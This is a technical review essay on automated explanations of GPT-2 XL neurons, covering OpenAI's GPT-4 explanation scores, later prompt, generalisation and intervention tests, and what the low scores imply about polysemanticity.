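GPT-4 wrote the original explanations from top excerpts, so it had little evidence about text that *doesn't* activate a neuron. OpenAI tried to supply some by having GPT-4 revise its explanations:

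1. GPT-4 reads its existing explanation and comes up with possible counterexamples.
2. The researchers run this text through the subject model and record the neuron's activations.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the explanation in light of the activations.

The slides illustrate this with a neuron that GPT-4 first explained as responding to "all". New sentences containing "all" didn't produce high activations, and the revised explanation was "not all". This is the same kind of mistake as explaining the "don't stop" neuron with "stop", and revision is well suited to correcting it.

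OpenAI reports that revision raised scores but gives no figure for the gain in its announcement. The top-and-random score would probably understate the improvement, because the five random excerpts may not contain a plain "all", and even if they do, one false alarm would lower the original explanation's score only slightly.

Revision is less useful when an explanation is too narrow, because GPT-4 bases the counterexamples on the existing explanation. If a neuron responds to citations and cooking but the explanation mentions only citations, GPT-4 is unlikely to test a recipe. A polysemantic neuron's explanation could therefore still cover only one of its triggers after several rounds of revision.

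Finding good counterexamples is also a problem. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao and Dan Mossing with "many crucial investigations into negative finding", which presumably means the search for text that fits an explanation but leaves the neuron inactive. Two years later, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) observed in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations of sparse-autoencoder features still tended to be too broad. They address this by testing each explanation on close negatives, which they find by searching for similar sentences.

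MAIA, a system for explaining the units of image models, takes the idea further. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images and design its own experiments. The model can generate a picture, edit it, check how the unit's activation changes and then decide what to try next. For example, it might replace a dog with a cat and leave the background alone. In tests on artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older method that makes only one attempt, and slightly preferred them to explanations from people who had the same tools.

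### Neuron puzzles

OpenAI's researchers had also used artificial neurons. They designed 19 "neuron puzzles" by hand, each a pattern of activations that fits a particular explanation. A puzzle for "not all", for example, would be a set of sentences in which the "all" in "not all" has a high activation and every other token has zero. The explainer's task is to recover the explanation from the activations.

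Puzzles remove the other reasons for a low score. Each has a correct answer that fits in a short phrase, so polysemanticity isn't an issue, and you can compare the explainer's answer with the correct one without a simulator. If GPT-4 fails a puzzle, either it is a poor explainer or the examples don't contain enough information. OpenAI checked the second possibility with a human baseline from one person, Rajan Troll.

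Lee and colleagues later ran the puzzles with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generating three explanations per puzzle with each prompt. They used an embedding model to turn the explanations into vectors, then measured the cosine similarity between each generated explanation and the correct one. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842 and GPT-4 averaged 0.856. GPT-4 also scored higher than GPT-3.5 with each of the four alternative prompts they tested, by 0.012 to 0.019. The standard errors were about 0.005.

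GPT-4 is therefore probably better at the puzzles, but these figures don't show how many it solved. Lee and colleagues give no similarity for unrelated explanations, so it's unclear how good 0.856 is. Embedding similarity can also be high for a wrong answer, since "all" and "not all" are similar phrases but only one would be the right answer to that puzzle.

### Shorter prompts

In their main experiment on real neurons, Lee and colleagues tested four prompts that leave the text intact instead of putting a number after every token. They counted a token as highly active if its activation was in the top 10%.

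- **Summary** gives the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the highly active tokens.
- **Highlight** puts square brackets around those tokens, as in "in recognition of his [seminal] contributions".
- **Highlight Summary** has both the brackets and the list.
- **AVHS** also has both, and adds the activation value of each highly active token.

OpenAI's prompt was similar to Summary for neurons with few active tokens, because it repeated the tokens with non-zero activations after the full list. Summary leaves out the full list and the numbers.

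These are the average prompt lengths, and the average scores on randomly chosen neurons:

| Prompt | Tokens | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

The four new prompts use 1.7 to 2.6 times fewer tokens than the original. With GPT-3.5, all four scored higher than the original, and the Summary prompt raised the score by 30%. With GPT-4, the differences are smaller than the standard errors. GPT-4 evidently handled the original layout better than GPT-3.5 did.

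With the Summary prompt, GPT-3.5 scored around 0.12, as high as GPT-4 did with any prompt. This is some of the best evidence that the explainer wasn't the main problem, because if explanations had limited the scores, GPT-4 should have stayed ahead once both models had a readable prompt. The matching scores suggest that the limit came from something the models shared, such as the simulator, the top excerpts or the neurons themselves.

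The layout often makes no difference because the prompts produce nearly identical explanations. For neuron 546 in layer 0, the five prompts produced explanations such as "words related to retail and stores" and "words and phrases related to retail and stores". GPT-4 is more likely to make mistakes on other neurons. Lee and colleagues give the example of neuron 541 in layer 5, which GPT-4 explained as "words ending in 'amy'" with the original prompt and as "adjectives related to texture" with Highlight. The excerpts presumably contained words like "creamy", and with the brackets GPT-4 looked for a shared meaning in words that had only their spelling in common. The raters gave the original prompt's explanation 4.2 out of 5 and Highlight's 2.6.

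The main reason to use the shorter prompts is therefore cost. Lee and colleagues estimate that explaining 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 cost $200 for all five prompts together. Dividing that in proportion to prompt length gives about $71 for the original prompt and $29 for Summary, or roughly $22,000 and $9,000 for all of GPT-2 XL. A shorter explanation prompt doesn't reduce the cost of simulation.

The new format also leaves room for more or longer excerpts, which Lee and colleagues suggest adding. Most of the models they used could take only about 4,096 tokens, and the original prompt filled more than half of that. Adding excerpts might help more than changing the format, especially if the extra excerpts showed weaker activations, but their comparison didn't test this because it changed only the format and kept the same few-shot examples.

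### Human ratings and selected neurons

Five of the researchers also judged the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They used neurons with published scores above 0.35, looked at each neuron's activations in OpenAI's viewer, and rated how strongly they agreed that its explanation was good. Their ratings showed a similar pattern to the simulated scores. With GPT-3.5, the Summary prompt averaged 4.31 out of 5 and the original prompt 3.49. With GPT-4, all five prompts averaged between 4.27 and 4.40, and none was significantly better than the others.

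These ratings are surprisingly high. A 4 means "agree", yet when Lee and colleagues simulated neurons chosen by the same rule, GPT-4's explanations scored only about 0.23. Some of the gap must come from the simulator, which was weaker than GPT-4. But a person who compares a phrase with a page of strong activations can also be too generous. For example, the raters gave 4.6 to "Phrases implying successful achievement or performance" for a neuron in layer 42. That explanation may fit every passage in the viewer and still not be enough to predict which token in a phrase the neuron will be active on.

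Choosing neurons for their high published scores also favors GPT-4 with the original prompt, as Lee and colleagues noticed in their own results. OpenAI used that combination to obtain the scores, so the selected neurons are ones where it happened to work well.

Suppose two prompts are equally good. Each scores 0.2 on half the neurons and 0.4 on the other half, and a neuron's score with one prompt is unrelated to its score with the other. If you keep only the neurons where the first prompt scored above 0.35, the first prompt averages 0.4 on them and the second averages 0.3. The first prompt looks much better only because you used its scores to choose the neurons.

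In Lee and colleagues' data the bias is small. With GPT-4, the original prompt scored highest on the selected neurons, at 0.228 against 0.225 for Summary, but ranked fourth on random ones. The bias also can't explain the improvement with GPT-3.5, where Summary beat the original prompt by 0.293 to 0.242 on the selected neurons, even though the selection may have favored the original.

More surprisingly, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.293, well above the 0.225 for GPT-4's with the same prompt. The two explainers were given different samples of neurons, but the gap is more than ten times the standard error. Perhaps the simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, was better at applying phrases written by a closely related model. If so, the score partly measures how well the explainer and simulator suit each other.

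Lee and colleagues also ran a cheaper test on 3,880 neurons, measuring the embedding similarity between GPT-3.5's explanations and OpenAI's published ones. All four new prompts produced explanations closer to the published ones than the original prompt did. This is reasonable evidence that the new prompts are better for the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, whose published scores range from 0.83 to 0.98. It is much weaker evidence for random neurons, because an explanation can be closer to a bad published one without being any better.

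### Newer models

In 2024, the research organisation Transluce published automatic descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. These scored 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. In OpenAI's study, the human descriptions scored higher.

Most of the fourfold difference between the score of 0.61 in Transluce's test and 0.15 in OpenAI's must come from the tests themselves. Descriptions written by people scored 0.55 in Transluce's test and 0.18 in OpenAI's, and people can't have become three times better at describing neurons in a year.

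The scores from OpenAI's and Transluce's tests can't be compared directly. Llama computes each neuron's activation by multiplying two readings of the residual stream, so its neurons can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. Transluce described the two separately, while OpenAI set negative values to zero. Transluce also scored its descriptions over a different range of activations and with a different simulator. The comparison between automatic and human descriptions within each test is still useful. The automatic ones scored slightly worse than people's in OpenAI's test and slightly better in Transluce's.

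Explaining and scoring GPT-2 XL's neurons again with current models would settle the question most directly. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such results for the whole model. Chen's re-analysis comes closest, but it covers only 400 neurons and keeps GPT-4's explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) still relies on the 2023 result that about 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8.

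Researchers have instead applied the procedure to other models. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to explain and score every neuron in a model trained to switch off many of its own units. Even with this cheaper explainer, cost and time limited the analysis to one of the models in the study. OpenAI had also found that training models with different activation functions improved their explanation scores. That approach can't help with GPT-2 XL, which is already trained, but it shows that scores depend on the neurons as well as on the explainer.

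Re-scoring GPT-2 XL would also require a better scoring method. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test of known units in GPT-2 XL, Pearson correlation identified the correct explanations almost perfectly on uniformly sampled inputs (0.999), but less reliably on a mixture of top and random inputs (0.770). With that mixture, a stronger explainer could write a better explanation without getting a higher score.

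## Whether the highest-scoring explanations hold on new text and under intervention

OpenAI scored its explanations only on excerpts from its own sample of text. In work presented at a workshop in Singapore in December 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the best explanations in two harder ways. They wrote new sentences based on each explanation to see whether it still predicted the neuron's activity, and they changed activations inside GPT-2 XL to see whether the output changed to match the explanation. They had discussed their tests with William Saunders and Henk Tillman, two of the ten people who worked on OpenAI's paper.

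### Turning an explanation into a test

Testing an explanation on new text requires first deciding which text it covers. Huang and colleagues treat each explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases for the same years, so in practice they use a short list. They count an explanation as correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no others.

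They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 they counted with scores of at least 0.8. Each neuron got two sets of sentences:

- **Sentences that fit the explanation.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and wrote a sentence around each. The neuron should be active on all of them.
- **Sentences that activate the neuron.** The researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron is active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covers each one. It should cover all of them.

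The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters in a token as input, so they used a program to check those cases. They removed sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

If $E$ is the set of test strings that the explanation covers and $A$ is the set on which the neuron is active, then

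$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E\cap A|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. When a string has several tokens, only the highest activation among them counts.

### What the neurons did

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56. On average, a neuron was therefore inactive on about seven of every 20 sentences that fit its explanation, and the explanation didn't cover half of the strings that activated the neuron.

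These results are poor for explanations that scored in the top 0.6%, but far better than chance. When Huang and colleagues paired the same explanations with random neurons from a layer, the F1 score was 0.00.

Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. If both figures are averages over explanations, only about one in eight can have been about form.

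Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's explanation score, so a higher explanation score didn't mean that the explanation worked better on new text.

Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons. They took the neurons in a layer whose explanations were closest in meaning to the one under test, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum with a threshold) to detect the concept from their activations:

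| Neurons in the group | F1, chosen by explanation | F1, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations hardly helped. Random neurons had an F1 score of 0.69, but a probe that always predicted the concept would score 0.67 if half the test sentences contained it.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports another test on generated text, using selected neurons from an early, a middle and a late layer of GPT-2 XL. The score is how often a text written to fit a neuron's explanation activates the neuron more than a control text does, so chance is 0.5. OpenAI's explanations averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.73).

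PRISM writes five descriptions per neuron. The best of the five averaged 0.85, while the average PRISM description scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's. Much of the advantage over OpenAI's comes from picking the best of five, because when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65.

### Two kinds of mistake

Huang and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error for the same neurons:

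| Explanation | Active, as predicted | Inactive, though the text fits | Active, though the text doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "days of the week" | "every Wednesday evening" | "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery…" | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" | "Their hostility towards each other was palpable" |
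| "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" | "They blamed themselves" | "She prepared herself" | "gave the doorknob a twist" |
| "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots" | "Raspberry Pi" | "Ubuntu" | "He obtained a restraining order" |

The "days of the week" explanation shows how a good score can hide a wrong rule. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at a neuron with this explanation and found that its errors on days of the week came when the word "on" didn't precede the day. The neuron was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". (This may not be the neuron in the table, which was active on "Wednesday" after "every".)

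If the top excerpts mostly contain phrases like "on Monday", the descriptions "days of the week" and "certain names after 'on'" fit them equally well. GPT-4 chose "days of the week", the more natural description. A "Thursday" without "on" before it would show the mistake, but OpenAI's five random excerpts would seldom contain one.

In another case, GPT-4 explained a neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one adjective, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". If the explanation were right, the neuron would have been inactive on "drastic", "enormous" and "momentous", but its activations on these words had much the same distribution as its activations on words for small things. An explanation such as "how big or important something is" would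 have covered both.

GPT-4 described half of this neuron's one fairly coherent trigger. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that missed some of their neuron's triggers and found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of the named concept. For example, a neuron explained by the word "below" was also active on "above". In most of the 100 cases, however, the neuron was active on a coherent concept unrelated to the explanation.

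### How far to trust the precision and recall

Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as firing, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 5. With a higher threshold, fewer of the fitting sentences would count as active while their total number stayed the same, so 0.64 is the highest precision these sentences allow.

The same threshold may understate recall. If a neuron's activation reaches 5 on days of the week and 0.05 on scattered other words, those other words all count as misses. Bills and colleagues claim only that an explanation that scores 0.8 covers most of the neuron's strongest activations, so low recall over all positive activations doesn't contradict them. But the weak activations can't all be background noise, because random neurons were active on almost none of the sentences in the baseline. And the neuron for small changes responded about as strongly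 to large ones.

Recall also depends on the mix of sentences. If Huang and colleagues pooled their two sets, as the formula implies, adding sentences that fit the explanation would raise recall even if the neuron and the explanation stayed the same.

Generated sentences give every example of a concept the same weight, however rare it is. Suppose a neuron responds to ten common colours, which account for 95% of colour words in ordinary text, and ignores ten rare ones such as magenta. A test with one sentence for each colour gives a precision of 0.50, while in ordinary text the explanation "colour words" would be right for about 95% of colour words. The lower figure is relevant to whether the rule is correct, and the higher one to predicting the neuron's typical behaviour.

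GPT-3.5 also writes tidy, self-contained sentences, unlike the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The researchers told it not to begin a sentence with the test word, but three of the 20 sample sentences they print do, including "Treasure the moments you spend with your loved ones". GPT-2 XL uses a different token for a word at the start of a text than for the same word after a space, so a neuron could fail to activate on the word for that reason alone. The hand check may have caught some of these cases, and they are unlikely to account for all the errors.

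Oikarinen and colleagues approve of the overall design used by Huang and colleagues, which measures precision on generated text and recall on existing text. They argue that generated text is a poor basis for a score by itself, because the ordinary text used as negative examples may also contain the concept. Measuring recall on existing text reduces this problem. But they also point out that sorting activations into active and inactive discards information, and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

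The correlation of −0.1 needs a different correction. All 300 explanations scored at least 0.8, and a correlation usually shrinks when one of the quantities covers only a narrow range. If $\rho$ is the correlation over all neurons and $u$ is the standard deviation of the selected scores divided by that of all scores, the correlation you would expect in the selected group is roughly

$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+u^2\rho^2}}$$

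Chen's sample implies a standard deviation of about 0.20 for all scores. For scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.98, it is about 0.05, so the ratio $u$ is about 0.25. A correlation of 0.6 over the whole model would then shrink to about 0.18 among the top neurons. With 300 explanations, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with true values between about −0.21 and 0.01, so the narrow range probably isn't the only reason the measured correlation is so low. The explanation score seems to be a poor way to rank explanations that score above 0.8. Huang and colleagues didn't test any low-scoring explanations, so their results don't show whether these explanations are better than ones that score 0.2.

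Leo Gao, who found the "don't stop" neuron, later worked with other OpenAI researchers on *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The paper accepts one of Huang and colleagues' main criticisms, though it isn't a direct reply to them. It says the 2023 score "disproportionately depends on recall" and uses the "don't stop" neuron as its example.

This result and Huang and colleagues' finding that recall was lower than precision can both be true, because they concern different activations. An explanation gets a high OpenAI score by covering the strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues measured how much it covers of everything above zero, so an explanation can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

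### Swapping a neuron's activation

An explanation might perfectly describe what activates a neuron but reveal little about how GPT-2 XL produces its output. For example, the model could represent the year in one neuron but use others to predict the next word. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses a neuron to produce its output by running interchange interventions, which copy an activation from one text to another.

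They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a source text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. The model's normal answer is 2001.
2. Run it on a base text, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. The normal answer here would be 2024.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001, as if it had read the source text. If it still answers 2024, the intervention has failed.

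Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of text pairs for which the answer changes as expected:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(s)$ is the model's run on source text $s$, and $M_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ is its run on base text $b$ with the neuron's activation replaced by its value on $s$. The function $\tau$ extracts the part of the output that matters, such as the year or the tense of a verb. The term inside the sum is 1 if the two runs agree on that part and 0 if they don't, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The method extends to a group of neurons by swapping all their activations at once.

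An interchange intervention inserts a real activation from another text and checks that the output changes in a particular way, whereas ablation scoring inserts simulated activations and checks that the output stays the same.

The experiments used 12 tasks, two for each of the six common concepts that Huang and colleagues had found in the explanations. One task for each concept was:

| Concept | Text, with the expected continuation in bold |
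|---|---|
| Numbers | The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (**3.2** |
| Verbs | They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also **played** |
| Locations | The capital of Canada is **Ottawa** |
| Names of people | Alice didn't come because **she** |
| Time expressions | Yesterday was Wednesday, February 1st 2020. Today is **Thursday** |
| Plural forms | We saw the trees, which **were** |

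Each task had at least 30 strings to fill the template, and the researchers confirmed that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for all of them. Otherwise, a failed swap might only mean the model couldn't do the task. They then formed 256 random pairs of base and source texts. In layers 1 to 24, they swapped activations at the word that expresses the concept, and in later layers at the last token before the answer.

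### Neurons chosen by explanation, at random and by correlation

Since many neurons have similar explanations, the researchers mostly swapped groups. They chose the top $K$% of neurons, with $K$ ranging from 1 to 100, in three ways:

- **By explanation.** These are the neurons with the highest explanation scores for the concept.
- **At random.** Any useful explanation should select neurons that do better than these.
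- **By token correlation.** These are the neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens in the test texts.

Neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random ones but far worse than neurons chosen by token correlation. Huang and colleagues conclude that choosing neurons at random would work about as well as using the explanations to decide which weights to edit.

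Swapping all the MLP neurons changed the model's answers on every task, most strongly in the first layer. Neurons in the middle and later layers had an effect only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing one neuron was enough.

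A neuron may contribute to the model's choice and still fail this test. Suppose 20 neurons contribute equally to the choice between 2024 and 2001, and 2024 leads by 5 logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If swapping all 20 gives 2001 a 5-logit lead instead, each swap shifts the difference by half a logit. Swapping one neuron lowers the probability of 2024 from 99.3% to 98.9%, so the answer stays the same and the accuracy is zero. The answer doesn't change to 2001 until the eleventh swap.

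This can't fully explain the result for groups, because token correlation found groups of the same size that did change the answer. But token correlation had an advantage, because it selects neurons by their activations on the same texts used in the test, whereas GPT-4 wrote its explanations from other text and had no access to the tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore expected token correlation to do better. The more meaningful failure is that the explanations rarely beat random selection.

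Even that comparison provides little evidence about the rarer concepts. The smallest group, 1% of a layer, contains 64 neurons. Only 0.1% of explanations mention plural forms, so an average layer has about six neurons with such explanations. The other 58 neurons in the group must have explanations about something else, so the group would be nearly random however accurate those six explanations were.

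The explanations beat random selection for numbers, which were also tested most fairly, with about 830 neurons per layer. The strongest evidence from this test comes from verbs and locations, where the explanations didn't help even though there were about 580 and 260 neurons per layer, enough to fill the smaller groups.

Even the smallest groups in the intervention test must also include many neurons with weaker explanations, because an average layer has only about 35 neurons that score 0.8 or more across all concepts combined. A fair test of the highest-scoring explanations would need to swap only their neurons and compare them with random groups of the same size.

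How much an explanation should have to predict is also debatable. Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a neuron, like OpenAI's, from explanations of how it affects the output. A neuron could respond to place names and help the model predict that the next word is "in" or needs a capital letter. It would not help the model recall the capital of Canada, but "place names" would still correctly describe its input. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a different task might reveal an effect, but argue that each failure should lower confidence in the explanation. Atkinson and Feucht agree that predicting activations isn't enough and that explanations need to be tested by intervention.

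### Whether English is precise enough

Because phrases like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" have no fixed meaning, Huang and colleagues also question whether explanations should be in ordinary English at all. The choice of reading can decide whether an explanation passes. Take a neuron that is active only on full stops. If "specifically periods" restricts the explanation to full stops, its precision is 1. If the explanation covers all sentence-ending punctuation, and a third of the test sentences end in full stops, a third in question marks and a third in exclamation marks, its precision is 0.33. (Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, so vagueness probably isn't the main cause of their 0.64.)

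Huang and colleagues' own example, "years between 2000 and 2003", is also ambiguous. It might or might not include 2000 and 2003, and they had to decide that it does. People settle such questions by asking each other what they meant, but OpenAI's method provides only the finished phrase. You could restrict explanations to a part of English with fixed meanings, but then readers would need training to interpret them. Huang and colleagues suggest that in that case it may be better to use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

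There is a good case for keeping English explanations, and Huang and colleagues make part of it themselves. Anyone can read English, and its flexibility lets a small vocabulary describe a wide range of things. Formal explanations have trouble doing the same. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tried Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a feature by short token sequences with wildcards. It shortens a text that activates the feature until only the necessary ending remains, then tests which remaining tokens can be replaced.

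The resulting pattern has an exact meaning, so a computer can check it on large amounts of text without calling GPT-4. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 for one feature in the paper, but 0.06 and 0.05 for another. The researchers say the method captures only very simple patterns. It could describe "stop" after "don't", but it would have to list phrases one by one to describe "language related to something being groundbreaking". A program would need a similar list, or would have to call a language model to decide what counts as groundbreaking, which would make the explanation vague again.

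OpenAI's procedure also gives each phrase a more precise meaning than its wording does, because the simulator must turn it into a predicted activation for every token. If GPT-4 reads "specifically periods" and predicts 6 on a question mark, the phrase is scored as a prediction of 6 for that token. The drawback is that another simulator might predict 2, and a person reading the phrase sees neither number.

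You can also improve an explanation without asking GPT-4 what it meant. For example, you can run GPT-2 XL on sentences that end in question marks and, if the neuron doesn't activate on the question marks, rewrite the phrase as "full stops but not question marks", which is still plain English. The harder problem is the cost of running such checks for every explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used token patterns partly because measuring precision with GPT-4 was so expensive. Its researchers still hoped to find an affordable way to estimate precision for any explanation in English.

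## What the scores show about polysemanticity

A neuron that responds to five unrelated things will usually get a bad score for a one-sentence explanation. Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons did get bad scores, so it's tempting to conclude that most of them are polysemantic. They may well be, but a low score has other possible causes:

| Possible cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron has several unrelated triggers | The explanation mentions citations but not cooking instructions | Sort a wide range of activating text by topic |
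| The neuron has one trigger with no short name | A theme that people recognise only after many passages | Write new text that fits the theme |
| GPT-4 explains or simulates badly | "Numbers" for the pattern break neuron | Use people or other models instead |
| The excerpts are unrepresentative | "Stop" for the "don't stop" neuron | Test the explanation on new text |

GPT-4's effect on the scores is the easiest to isolate, because you can replace GPT-4 and keep the same neurons. Explanations written by people scored only slightly higher, and most scores would probably stay low even with a better simulator. The choice of excerpts is harder to rule out as a cause of low scores. OpenAI released text from several activation bands, which can reveal a weaker trigger, but a random sample may miss a rare one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a hypothetical unit that is active only on mentions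 of Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. Five random excerpts have about a 3% chance of including either.

The scores can't distinguish between the first two causes, both of which OpenAI suggested. The forum post *Polysemanticity is a Misnomer* argues that GPT-2 XL's neurons mostly have a single, rather abstract theme, such as concluding remarks in a sales email or modern fears like 5G conspiracies. Of the neurons its author often sees, the closest to polysemantic are those that respond to both erotic stories and cooking instructions. The author suggests that even these two subjects share a theme of pleasure and the word "cream".

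That is one person's impression, and it's easy to find a theme once you know the triggers. One way to test it is to check whether the neuron is also active on descriptions of other pleasures, such as a massage or a hot bath. If it's active only on sex and recipes, "pleasure" is just a label for two separate triggers.

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* uses GPT-2 Small's own weights and internal representations to group the texts that activate a neuron, which avoids the problem of finding an English name. Two texts that a person would consider unrelated may be similar inside the model, and the method can use this similarity to measure how polysemantic the neuron is.

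### How many triggers would explain a score of 0.15

Suppose a neuron is equally active on $k$ unrelated triggers and inactive on everything else. Each trigger occurs on a share $q$ of tokens, and no token contains two. The explanation names one trigger, and the simulator applies it perfectly. On random text the score is

$$\rho = \frac{q-kq^2}{\sqrt{kq(1-kq)\;q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-kq}{k(1-q)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

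The approximation holds when the triggers are rare. The score is 0.71 with two triggers and 0.5 with four, and it would take about 44 triggers to lower it to 0.15.

However, OpenAI's average of about 0.15 is a top-and-random score, so I need to adjust the calculation. Suppose each of the five top excerpts in the test contains one of the $k$ triggers, picked at random, and the random excerpts contain none. If $m$ of the five top excerpts contain the trigger named in the explanation, the score is about $\sqrt{m/5}$. If none do, the simulator predicts no activity anywhere, and I count the score as zero.

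Averaging over the possible values of $m$ gives the last column:

| Equal triggers | Score on random text | Average top-and-random score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Fourteen is far fewer than 44, but still more than "a few". Jeff Wu's estimate of five or six things per neuron would give an average top-and-random score of 0.31 to 0.36, about twice what OpenAI found.

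The triggers needn't be equal, of course. If trigger $j$ occurs on a share $q_j$ of tokens and produces an activation of $h_j$, an explanation that names only the first trigger scores roughly

$$\rho \approx \sqrt{\frac{q_1h_1^2}{\sum_j q_jh_j^2}}$$

on random text. Take a neuron whose activation reaches 5 on legal citations, which make up one token in 100,000, and 3 on cooking instructions, which make up one in 1,000. The explanation "legal citations" would score 0.16. Two triggers can therefore do as much damage on random text as 37 equal ones, if GPT-4 only finds out about the rare one.

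But the same neuron would do very well on OpenAI's usual test. OpenAI's sample of 3.84 million tokens would contain about 38 citation tokens, probably enough to fill all the top excerpts, including those GPT-4 reads and those used in the test. The five random excerpts would probably contain no cooking tokens, in which case the score would be close to 1. If they contained one cooking token, and each top excerpt contained one citation token, the score would still be about 0.97.

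A polysemantic neuron can get a high score if one trigger dominates its top excerpts. This seems to happen in practice. Huang and colleagues tested only neurons that scored at least 0.8, and many of these were also active on coherent concepts that their explanations didn't mention. Unequal triggers are therefore unlikely to explain a low top-and-random score. Polysemanticity lowers that score much only when several triggers, rather than one, account for the strongest activations.

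Even a few triggers per neuron can help explain the low scores if other faults lower them further. Four equal triggers bring the average down to 0.43. If the explanation leaves out some context, so that the neuron is active on only a quarter of the tokens the explanation covers, the score halves. If GPT-4's predictions also have a correlation of 0.7 with those of a perfect reader, the result is 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.15. These figures are invented, but none is extreme, and their product matches OpenAI's average.

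### Attempts to count a neuron's meanings

If GPT-4's single sentence is the problem, several sentences should do better. Liu and colleagues built NeuronScope to write them, and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It uses language models in four roles:

1. The first reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a broad explanation that keeps every plausible trigger.
2. The second splits this into separate conditions, each of which a test could prove wrong.
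3. The third groups conditions with similar meanings, using an embedding model.
4. The fourth revises the explanation for each group, using its score as feedback. The gains mostly stop after five rounds.

These are the results for the earliest and latest layers they tested:

| Model | Layer | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 5.05 | 0.453 | 0.508 |
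| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 4.48 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2.48 | 0.600 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 2.32 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 2.29 | 0.489 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 2.42 | 0.475 | 0.574 |

Across all layers, the average is between 2.2 and 5.5 meanings per neuron. If GPT-2 XL's neurons were similar, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule would predict scores between 0.43 and 0.67 for an explanation that named one meaning correctly.

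The scores after revision support the same conclusion. NeuronScope is meant to explain each group of texts separately, which should remove most of the penalty for a neuron having several triggers. Yet the scores only reach 0.39 to 0.66. Either the groups are still mixed, or something besides polysemanticity makes the activations hard to predict.

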